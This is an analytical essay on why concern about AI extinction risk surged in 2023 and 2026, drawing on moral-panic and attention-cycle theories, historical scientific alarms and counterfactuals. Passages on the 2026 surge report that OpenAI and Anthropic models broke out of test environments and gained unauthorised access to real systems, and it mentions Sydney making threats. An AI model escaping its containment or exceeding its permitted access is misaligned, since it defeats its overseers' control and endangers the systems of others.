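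CSIS, a Washington think tank, published an openly circular version of the argument, in which it assumed the warnings were wrong and asked only why people make them. It also listed earlier failed predictions of disaster, including the "population bomb" and peak oil, which are a fair reason to be wary of such predictions. But no such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to write it.

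Goode also suggests indirect signs that a fear is disproportionate, such as false horror stories, overheated language and proposals to suspend normal rights. Some of these signs were present in 2023. *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres. Yet people would probably say such things about a real danger of extinction too, so the signs are not conclusive.

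Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to show that fears about child pornography on the internet were exaggerated. Jenkins had to study the threat before he could judge the reaction to it, and when he did, he found that the problem was real and that people had neglected it.

### The case for calling it a panic

Weiss-Blatt, who called 2023 "the year of AI panic", bases much of her case on who funded the warnings and how the press competed to publish them. She also has some evidence about readers. Her later article in Freethink cites a *Guardian* journalist who reported that an article on the worst AI could do had five times as many readers as one on the best. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it came out.

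These figures show that frightening articles about AI were popular, but not that they were wrong. Karen Hao, one of the journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed, gave a simpler reason why AI had caused more alarm than social media: "Its implications are more extreme, so it generates more extreme sentiment."

Critcher describes three explanations researchers have proposed for how moral panics start. The first is that they begin with widespread anxiety. The second is that an elite knowingly exaggerates a danger to divert attention from problems it cannot or will not solve, which is close to the charge that AI executives used the risk of extinction as a distraction. The third is that organised groups with a cause of their own drive the panic, and Weiss-Blatt's account is closest to this one.

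Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, offered a more psychological explanation. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, adding that it is exciting to be afraid. Garland likewise thinks scholars often overlook how much people enjoy a moral panic. Excitement may well explain why readers shared the warnings, but it is a weaker explanation for Bengio's own warnings, since he found it painful to think that his life's work might prove destructive.

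### Hype, boredom and the return of attention

The hype cycle comes from the consulting firm Gartner, which has used it since the 1990s to describe new technologies. A breakthrough attracts interest, and expectations climb to a peak that the technology cannot meet. Disappointment follows, which Gartner calls the "trough of disillusionment". As people gradually learn what the technology is good for, expectations settle at a realistic level, and mainstream use starts to grow quickly. In August 2023 Gartner placed generative AI at the peak.

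Gartner's hype cycle describes hopes for a new technology, but fear of AI can follow the same path, since only a very capable machine could overpower humanity. Will Douglas Heaven wrote in June 2023 that "AI doom follows AI hype." Low (2023), who reposted the article, blamed technology companies for exaggerating what their products would do for humanity. On this reading, people would stop worrying once AI fell short of its makers' claims.

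In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs proposed a cycle that deals directly with public problems. The table compares its five stages, as listed in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), with the history of catastrophic AI risk.

| Downs's stage | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Specialists work on the risk for years with little public attention |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | The open letters and the Bletchley summit, 2023 |
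| Realising the costs of significant progress | The fight over California's SB 1047, 2024 |
| Gradual decline of public interest | Worry about extinction falls in YouGov's polls by late 2024, and governments turn to other aspects of AI in early 2025 |
| Post-problem | Attention stays lower but sometimes returns |

The events fit the stages reasonably well, but interest did not always fall for the reason Downs gave. He thought people would lose enthusiasm as they realised what a solution would cost. Searches about existential risk fell within months of their peak, a year before the fight over SB 1047, so people had probably just grown tired of the subject.

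The 1985 study also found that government organisations are most active during or just after the peak of public concern. Britain fits this pattern, since it set up its taskforce and safety institute between spring and November 2023.

Weiss-Blatt expected a backlash against the warnings in 2024, and later saw the mood shift from threat to opportunity. But attention returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), more senior people had already said much the same, but Coxon's warning reached a far larger audience.

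Downs allowed for such a return. Cahn quotes him describing the last stage as one of "lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest". This makes the model hard to refute, because both silence and a new surge fit it. The model also does not explain why the surge came in 2026. Lichtenberg points to growing public opposition to data centres, which had already made many people hostile to the industry. That July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also asked the American government to support ways of pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment.

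Gartner's cycle has a larger problem, because AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything 13 years sooner than they had forecast just a year earlier. The argument that the warnings depended on an exaggerated view of AI's abilities therefore now looks weaker. Fast progress does not show that a catastrophe is likely, but it removes one reason for dismissing the possibility.

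### How an availability cascade works

People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how this habit can spread a belief through a society. A striking event usually starts the process. Some people say they are worried, others hear them and become worried too, and each person who speaks up makes the danger easier to think of and so seem more plausible.

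Kuran and Sunstein describe two kinds of cascade that keep the process going. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject reasonably learn from those who seem to know more. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, whatever they privately believe.

Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. In their example, two residents say it is dangerous, and a third has doubts but agrees to avoid seeming stupid or callous. A fourth hears three worried people, not knowing that one is pretending, and becomes sincerely worried. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately try to start such a cascade, and note that their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both.

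In 2023, people clearly formed their views on AI risk partly by learning from others. Andrew Ng, for example, kept an open mind about extinction risk because he respected people who feared it. Max Tegmark behaved like an availability entrepreneur when he used Hinton's and Bengio's names to attract more signatures.

Social pressure is harder to assess because for years it had discouraged AI researchers from discussing extinction. Some of the sudden agreement in 2023 may have come from people finally saying what they already believed. Kuran and Sunstein's examples of cascades include the sudden fall of communism, when many people stopped hiding their opposition.

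Public dissent probably also limited the pressure to agree. Kuran and Sunstein cite an experiment in which Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length, a task with an obvious answer. A third gave wrong answers after everyone else in the room had done so on Asch's instructions. When one person disagreed with the group, the rate fell below 1 percent. Critics such as LeCun and Emily Bender made it much easier for others to reject the extinction warnings.

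The polls support only part of the theory. By June 2023, more Britons named AI as a likely cause of human extinction, which is consistent with the danger coming to mind more easily. But American concern did not keep rising after April, though it should have if repetition also made extinction more believable.

A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein say that availability campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, citing the struggle for black civil rights as one example. The investor Marc Andreessen similarly argues in *Availability Cascades* that neither the presence nor the size of any cascade shows how important its subject is. If fear of AI spread through imitation, that explains its popularity but does not refute it.

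### Why experts changed their minds

All these models help explain how quickly the warnings spread, why so many people repeated them and why interest then fell. They do much less to explain why leading scientists began issuing the warnings. People join an informational cascade because they lack reliable knowledge of their own. Kuran and Sunstein expect those who know a lot to be harder to sway, and few people knew more about neural networks than Hinton and Bengio.

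Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds about AI risk mainly in response to the new models. Imitation may have played some part, since Hinton also influenced Bengio, but Bengio signed the pause letter before Hinton left Google.

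## Earlier and later surges of alarm compared

Long before 2023, scientists had suddenly alarmed the public about recombinant DNA, nuclear winter, climate change and asteroids. Those cases help show which parts of the 2023 surge were ordinary. A closer comparison came in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, with much the same warning as in 2023, drew more than 100 million views.

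### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher on the course, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the plan.

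For two years the argument stayed among scientists. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about 80 people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, debating the hazards over beer until midnight. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, participants at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to take their concerns to the public.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* that asked researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, one kind built self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses. About 140 scientists then met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 and partly lifted the pause.

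The American government acted quickly. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, set up an advisory committee about three months after the letter and issued safety guidelines in June 1976.

The public had been arguing about biology for longer than that. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces the debate to the late 1950s and 1960s, when prominent scientists predicted human cloning and newspapers reported their ideas widely. The Asilomar meeting, held largely behind closed doors, narrowed this debate to laboratory safety. Critics later complained that it had left out ethical and social questions, much as critics of the extinction statement complained in 2023 that it had left out bias and surveillance.

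Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique, both signed the 1974 letter raising the alarm, when there was hardly any industry to defend. That November Stanford filed for a patent on the technique, and in 1976 Boyer helped found the company Genentech. Yi describes the commercial race that followed, in which a university team broke the new safety rules while cloning the insulin gene.

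### Smoke, heat and a comet

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cause a worldwide famine. Paul Crutzen and John Birks published early calculations about the smoke in 1982, and few people outside science noticed. On 30 October 1983 Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous for the television series *Cosmos*, described the theory in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. He and four colleagues presented their computer models in Washington the next day. *Science* did not publish their paper until 23 December.

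The organisers of the Washington conference had hired a public relations firm, and a large movement for a nuclear weapons freeze already existed. Television also helped when, on 20 November, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Sagan took part in the discussion broadcast afterwards.

People who built nuclear weapons did not share this alarm. Edward Teller, the best-known American weapons designer, argued that the scientists had overstated what they knew. Congress ordered the Defense Department to study the question, and in March 1985 the department reported that nuclear winter was possible but was no reason to change its policy. By 1986 other climate modellers were predicting milder cooling.

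The NASA climate scientist James Hansen had warned Congress about global warming in 1986 and 1987 with little effect. On 23 June 1988 he told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was not a chance variation. Washington was in a heat wave that day and much of the country was in a drought. The *New York Times* put the testimony on its front page. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from about four in ten in 1986 to nearly six in ten in 1988, though the drought may have contributed more to the rise than Hansen did.

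Hansen's testimony cannot have caused governments to set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for them. The panel first met five months after the testimony, but officials had been preparing it since 1987. Governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992. Oil, coal and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose binding cuts in emissions. Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting warming fairly accurately for years, while the company stressed the uncertainties in public.

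The delay was much longer with asteroids. Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In March 1989 astronomers discovered a sizeable asteroid only after it had passed the Earth, and the next year Congress asked NASA to study the threat. NASA's 1992 report recommended a search for large asteroids, but the search went unfunded.

In July 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. In March 1998 an astronomer announced that an asteroid might come dangerously close in 2028, and within about a day others had ruled out a collision. Two Hollywood films about impacts came out that summer. That year NASA adopted a goal of finding 90 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide within a decade.

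Some people could sell a defence against asteroids, even though nobody manufactures asteroids themselves. The historian Felicity Mellor has described how a small group of astronomers who promoted the threat met repeatedly with weapons scientists who were looking for new uses for their work.

The table compares these cases with 2023.

| Case | What set it off | Where the makers stood | Early government action |
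|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A planned experiment, then new cloning results | Inventors joined the warning and paused some work | Advisory committee after 3 months |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Computer models and a publicity campaign | A leading weapons designer disputed it | Defense Department report after 16 months |
| Climate change, 1988 | Senate testimony during a drought | Fossil fuel companies organised against cuts | International panel after 5 months, already planned |
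| Asteroids, 1990s | A near miss, then a comet hitting Jupiter | No makers, but weapons scientists offered defences | Study requested in 1990, search goal set in 1998 |
| AI, 2023 | Chatbots, then open letters | Heads of three leading companies joined the warning | British summit announced after 3 months |

### One resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

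According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of him, and he trained models rather than studying their safety.

The first post had over 115 million views by the next day and over 150 million the day after (Forlini, 2026). By 13 September it had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Two earlier resignations carried similar warnings. According to Lichtenberg, Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days.

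Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's. View counts overstate how many people read a post, because X can count the same user more than once and many people scroll past without reading. They are still useful for comparing the three posts, because all three appeared on X.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported the reply the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two colleagues also supported the account. On 13 September Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with most of what Coxon had said. Amodei had published a plan a day earlier for pacing AI development without stopping it.

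Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he was also gathering senators for a briefing the following week. His interest predated the surge; paddo notes that he was already working on a bill. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules.

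The polls are harder to interpret. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March. Worry was also high a year before the resignation. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

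Polls that repeat a question give better evidence of change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Some of the increase probably came before Coxon's post, because early in 2026 Democrats were already more worried than Republicans about technology ending the human race. Still, the increase among liberals contrasts with the surge of 2023, when overall concern was no higher in November than in April.

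### Data centres, colleagues or luck

The two surges had different triggers. No new chatbot prompted Coxon's resignation, and he was far less famous than Geoffrey Hinton. Alarm can evidently surge without a new product or a famous person raising it, although both may have mattered in 2023.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that opposition to data centres had already made the public receptive. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. Three polling organisations found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 64 percent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects that residents had blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026.

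Politicians had noticed the backlash against data centres before Coxon resigned. In August, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused permits for new data centres until regulators had checked their effects on electricity, water and local communities. *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash* (Waldman, 2026) treats this as a reversal by a shrewd politician who had spent years attracting the industry. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Republicans and AI executives that month as being in "full panic mode" over the backlash.

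The explanation is plausible because people who are angry about electricity bills might share a post accusing AI companies of recklessness without fearing extinction. It also fits the response from both parties. But opinion had already turned by July, when more than 1,100 AI company employees signed their letter about pacing development, and that letter did not attract comparable attention. The explanation also does not easily account for YouGov's finding that conservatives were no more worried about extinction than in 2023, even though hostility to data centres had spread among Republicans as well.

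Incidents at the AI companies may also have prepared the audience. That summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) adds that later accounts in August were much worse than the first announcements implied. Coxon called one of these incidents a warning shot. The nearest equivalent in 2023 was Sydney, which had made threats but could not carry them out. But the July letter also came after the first break-out, and it attracted much less attention.

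The July letter lacked a public argument among people at the same company. paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because earlier resignations had met with silence and this time senior colleagues agreed. Some observers call this a preference cascade, in which people reveal their private beliefs once others have done so. Hubinger's reply came early enough to help the post spread, and its estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade gave journalists a number for their headlines. But in 2023 the heads of three AI companies had already signed a warning about extinction, so insiders' agreement was less new than it may have seemed.

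Planning also played a part. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the first post, and paddo infers that he had briefed the newspaper in advance. Émile Torres, a persistent critic of the AI safety community, described the publicity as an apparent "coordinated effort" in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026). Organisers can arrange an early burst of attention this way, as they did with the letters of 2023, but they can't arrange 169 million views, because otherwise every campaign would get that many.

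The remaining explanation is luck. Lichtenberg points out that an availability cascade can start from something arbitrary, such as which accounts share a post first. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated a similar effect in 2006 by offering 48 unknown songs to more than 14,000 people on a website. They divided some visitors into eight groups and showed each group how often its own members had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but it was hard to predict how the others would do.

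Simple arithmetic shows why luck can matter so much. Suppose each view of a post leads, through sharing, to an average of *r* further views. If *r* is less than 1, then:

total views = starting views ÷ (1 − *r*)

Suppose three hypothetical posts each start with 100,000 views. With *r* at 0.9, a post ends up with 1 million views, about as many as Sharma's had after two days. With *r* at 0.984 it gets about 6 million, like Leike's, and with *r* at 0.9994 about 167 million, like Coxon's. The third rate of sharing is less than 2 percent higher than the second but produces about 27 times as many views. Real posts spread less regularly and eventually run out of new readers, but a small difference in causes can still produce an enormous difference in reach.

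Luck is therefore compatible with the other explanations. Anger about data centres, the break-outs and the colleagues' replies could each have made people slightly more willing to share the post, and a fortunate start could explain the rest of its spread. With only one such surge, nobody can measure how much each contributed.

### What recurs, and what was new in 2023

In all these cases, someone had given the warning before, with much less effect. Hansen's earlier testimony is the clearest example, because he gave nearly the same message in different weather. This supports the view that the content of the AI warnings cannot explain the timing of the 2023 surge. A visible event, such as a drought, a comet or the release of a chatbot, often helped. Nuclear winter had no such event beyond the research itself, but a television drama provided images.

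The scientists could also work through a protest movement, a Senate committee or a research agency. The first official response was usually a committee, a study or a meeting, and Britain's summit and testing institute were similar responses. Governments were slower to adopt measures that would cost an industry or an army a great deal, and in the case of nuclear winter the Pentagon kept its policy. The asteroid search was cheap but still took most of a decade to arrange.

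The most unusual feature of 2023 was that people selling the technology helped raise the alarm. Boyer and Cohen are the nearest precedent, but they signed their letter as university scientists, and it asked them to stop certain experiments. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran companies with competing products, and the statement they signed did not ask them to stop anything. Politicians who took up climate change soon faced organised opposition from industry, whereas Rishi Sunak could invite three chief executives who already agreed that the danger was serious. That probably made the issue easier for politicians to take up, and it left the criticism mainly to academics, start-ups and Meta.

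These comparisons can suggest causes but not establish them, because all four historical alarms succeeded in getting attention. If failed alarms also had eminent scientists and organised supporters, those features would not explain success. For example, an alarm in April 2000 failed, or at least succeeded much less, despite coming from a famous technologist criticising his own industry. Bill Joy, cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might lead to human extinction. The article caused a lively debate, but no government held a summit about it.

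## How histories and participants explain 2023, and the counterfactuals they use

Several books about the AI industry explain or imply why attention to catastrophic risk grew in 2023, and participants have given their own explanations. Many depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

### What the books argue

The journalist Karen Hao thinks money and social networks explain much of the attention to catastrophic AI risk. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, Hao (2025) describes how technology billionaires turned effective altruism from a niche philosophy into a large movement. Funding for the movement's AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. New recruits took jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind and spread the community's vocabulary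 through the industry. Many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, but Hao thinks the movement had by then given existential risk lasting prominence.

Her account explains why people in the industry were already discussing extinction. It explains the timing less well. FTX failed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public attention rose sharply just after the movement had lost one of its largest donors and much of its reputation.

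According to the climate news site Drilled, Hao sees AI as a colonial project, and this view shapes her account of Altman's Senate testimony. In a summary of her book *Empire of AI*, Altman steers the senators away from copyright and privacy and towards the dangers of future models. Officials bumped meetings that day with artists who had come to Washington to explain how image generators threatened their work. The hearing's transcript only partly supports this account of Altman's testimony, because he proposed licences for very powerful models but also discussed jobs when Senator Blumenthal raised the subject.

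The columnist Parmy Olson reaches a similar conclusion in *Supremacy*, a history of the race between OpenAI and DeepMind that draws on interviews with former employees of both. In her account, governments listened more to the AI safety community, which was louder and better funded, than to researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who study bias and other present harms. She reports that one gift from Vitalik Buterin to the Future of Life Institute was larger than the combined annual budgets of all the groups then campaigning on AI ethics.

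Olson also argues that talk of doom helped sell AI, because a technology that might destroy humanity sounds powerful enough to improve a company's profits. She writes that Altman seemed to attract more money the more he spoke about danger, for example in Congress. But the Microsoft investment she mentions next dates from January 2023, four months before he testified. Investment in generative AI start-ups did grow enormously that year, though the success of ChatGPT could explain that by itself. Olson told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that she saw no "Machiavellian intent" in either Altman or Hassabis.

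She probably overestimates how frightened people were. She describes much of the public as obsessed with the idea of machine overlords, and cites a Rethink Priorities poll on extinction. But in that organisation's April 2023 poll, most Americans said AI worried them little or not at all in daily life.

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is more hostile to the warnings. It opens with a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked his guests for their P(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna suspect that such estimates appeal to powerful people, who can "imagine themselves as heroes out to save humanity" while ignoring people AI has already hurt. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because of a facial recognition error.

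They present the point about heroism as a guess, and it would be hard to test. Vanity might explain why senators enjoyed the subject once it reached them, but probably not why it reached them in 2023, since senators were presumably just as vain in 2016, when few of them were talking about extinction.

Two biographies are more useful for explaining what happened than why the public responded. Keach Hagey's main argument in *The Optimist*, according to a summary, is that Sam Altman used technological optimism to gain power. The book grew out of a profile she co-wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* in spring 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, so it is partly a product of the attention that ChatGPT brought him. Sebastian Mallaby spoke with Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his biography, *The Infinity Machine*, according to the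 Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The book is therefore unusually detailed about Hassabis's motives, but much of that detail comes from Hassabis himself.

### What participants remember

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had thought hard about signing the extinction statement and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because Yann LeCun and others were saying there was nothing to worry about, and he wanted credible people to contradict them. He thinks it worked. If anyone now called the safety debate unnecessary, others could point to Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading laboratories. Hassabis also hoped the statement would open a conversation with governments, though he had discussed existential threats with Rishi Sunak six days before it was published.

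Others credit work they took part in. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the pause letter, says in AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the signatories "put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda". Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor who also signed, told AIM that politicians could now discuss the harms of AI, but he did not claim that the letter alone had made this possible.

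Altman credits ChatGPT with drawing the public's attention. In The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), he says the company could have kept working in its own building for five more years and produced something "jaw-dropping", but the public would have had no time to prepare. He believes OpenAI did people a great service by releasing ChatGPT.

People can honestly overrate their own efforts because they know less about everyone else's. Organisations also have donors or customers to impress. Critics of the warnings may be tempted to say that the safety community won attention only because it was rich, since they then need not ask whether their own arguments failed to persuade anyone.

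David Krueger, a partial exception, says he initiated the extinction statement but gives large language models much of the credit for changing AI researchers' minds. Stuart Russell's early warnings had given Krueger some hope that attitudes would change, though he still expected progress to be difficult. Around 2016 he first thought the subject might be going mainstream, but he was disappointed. Colleagues were less openly hostile by then, but when he told them AI might kill everyone, they politely changed the subject. In his account, researchers then saw from language models that the problems were real.

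This is more believable than a claim that flatters the person making it, though Krueger too is speaking in hindsight. What he wrote at the time doesn't have that problem. On 20 April 2023, three weeks after the pause letter became public, he was still asking in *New Scientist* why more experts weren't "weighing in". He was close to the campaign and evidently thought the letter had not been enough. Hinton left Google less than two weeks after the article.

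### How to use a counterfactual

A good counterfactual changes one thing and lets everything else respond as it plausibly would. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, for example, its competitors would still have been developing chatbots, so the imagined 2023 should still include some. The change should also be small and fairly late, because removing something from 2005 would alter so much that nobody could say what 2023 would have looked like.

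Without a particular cause, catastrophic AI risk might never have gained mainstream attention, or the attention might have come later, been smaller, or taken a different form. A cause can matter a great deal in one of these ways and hardly at all in the others.

Causes that strengthen each other raise a further problem, which the table illustrates with invented numbers. The numbers stand for the attention catastrophic risk would have received in 2023, where 100 is the amount it actually received.

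| | No organised campaign | Organised campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No popular chatbot | 5 | 10 |
| Popular chatbot | 40 | 100 |

Together the causes raise attention by 95 points. Removing the campaign lowers attention by 60 points, and removing the chatbot lowers it by 90. Those losses add up to 150, far more than 95, because much of the attention required both causes. In such a case Altman and Häggström could each truthfully say that most of the increase would not have happened without their side, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the attention each side caused.

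### No ChatGPT

The public's response to GPT-3 suggests, as partial evidence, that an impressive language model is not enough to alarm people. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, but by February 2022 the share of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of human extinction had barely risen.

Specialists reacted much more strongly. According to Hao, the leap in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 persuaded many of them that the danger was urgent, and this belief both encouraged the new funding and grew because of it. Some of that money came from FTX's success in cryptocurrency, so the increase in spending does not reflect alarm alone.

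GPT-3 differed from ChatGPT in several ways. It was less capable, OpenAI offered it mainly to developers, and it came out during a pandemic that already occupied people's attention. The comparison therefore shows that a new model could leave the public unmoved, but not whether ability or easy access made the difference in 2022. The summary of *Empire of AI* favours access, noting that GPT-3.5 already existed and that the chat interface let ordinary people experience it. This agrees with what ChatGPT's developers said.

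Even so, without ChatGPT, another chatbot would probably have become popular before long. By Hao's account, OpenAI's executives had planned to wait for GPT-4 and a more complete assistant, but they rushed out ChatGPT because they had heard that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. Altman's alternative of five more years in private is hard to believe, since his company was afraid of losing its lead within months.

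There is some evidence for a longer delay. Olson describes how Google built a conversational model, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly because it feared damage to its business and reputation. Without the shock of ChatGPT, Google might have kept waiting, and Anthropic might have hesitated too. But OpenAI would still have had GPT-4, which did much to change Bengio's mind and which the pause letter used as its threshold. The surge in attention would most likely have come some months later, and it might have been sharper because the first chatbot most people heard about would have been better.

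### ChatGPT without Hinton and Bengio

In this counterfactual, the models are the same, but Hinton retires quietly and Bengio keeps his doubts private. The best evidence that their silence would have mattered comes from the experience of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, who began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013. Krueger recalls that researchers who worked on neural networks dismissed Russell as belonging to an older school of AI. They could not dismiss Hinton or Bengio on those grounds, because the two had done more than almost anyone to make neural networks succeed. The comparison is imperfect, because Russell's early warnings also came before a chatbot made them seem urgent.

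But much of the attention came before Hinton spoke out. In a YouGov poll at the start of April, nearly half of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and the pause letter was already international news. Bengio had signed the letter, but his name did not make it famous. Two months later, Fortune still identified it as the one signed by Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak.

Other people would also have kept talking about AI risk. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society told Heaven that the "chorus of voices" had become too loud to ignore, which suggests that no single voice was essential. *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, in the newsletter Big Technology, credits both the pause letters and television interviews for the attention.

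Without Hinton and Bengio, press coverage in late March would have been nearly the same, but there would have been less of it in May. The warnings would also have been easier to dismiss as the opinions of Musk and Yudkowsky. The extinction statement would have been weakened most, because its organisers used Hinton's name to attract other signatures.

### ChatGPT without a decade of groundwork

This counterfactual may be impossible if taken literally, because the AI safety community helped create the companies. Landau-Taylor points out that DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another of the community's donors, was also an important early investor. Landau-Taylor says some leading figures in the community now regret helping to launch the companies.

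According to Hao, several of the projects behind OpenAI's success began as safety research, including training models with human feedback, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. Without any earlier groundwork on AI risk, there might have been no ChatGPT in 2022, and perhaps no OpenAI.

A later, smaller change gives a clearer answer. Suppose the companies and their models exist, but from 2020 onwards no nonprofits campaign about extinction and no donors fund them. Musk would probably still have warned about AI, as he had for years. Hinton might well have spoken out too, since he changed his mind because of what the models could do.

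But nobody would have had a list of supporters and experience writing open letters when GPT-4 came out. The British government would also have struggled to find people who could test models for catastrophic risks. Hao and Olson imply that researchers concerned with present harms would have had more influence. That seems likely in government, where officials had limited time and the safety community had placed its own experts.

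It is less certain that the later groundwork influenced the press. News articles already mentioned the danger of extinction before ChatGPT, and afterwards it made up a smaller share of the dangers that journalists attributed to AI. Journalists could recognize Hinton's fears as news without a nonprofit's help. Without the later groundwork, AI would have received about as much attention, but less of it would have concerned extinction, and governments would have had fewer proposals ready for dealing with that risk.

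### No executives' signatures

In the last counterfactual, the extinction statement is the same, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei decline to sign it. That day's news coverage would have lost its most surprising element. Roose began his *New York Times* article with industry leaders warning about the technology "they were building", and he could not have written the same sentence about professors. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the statement, also stressed that the heads of all three leading laboratories had signed.

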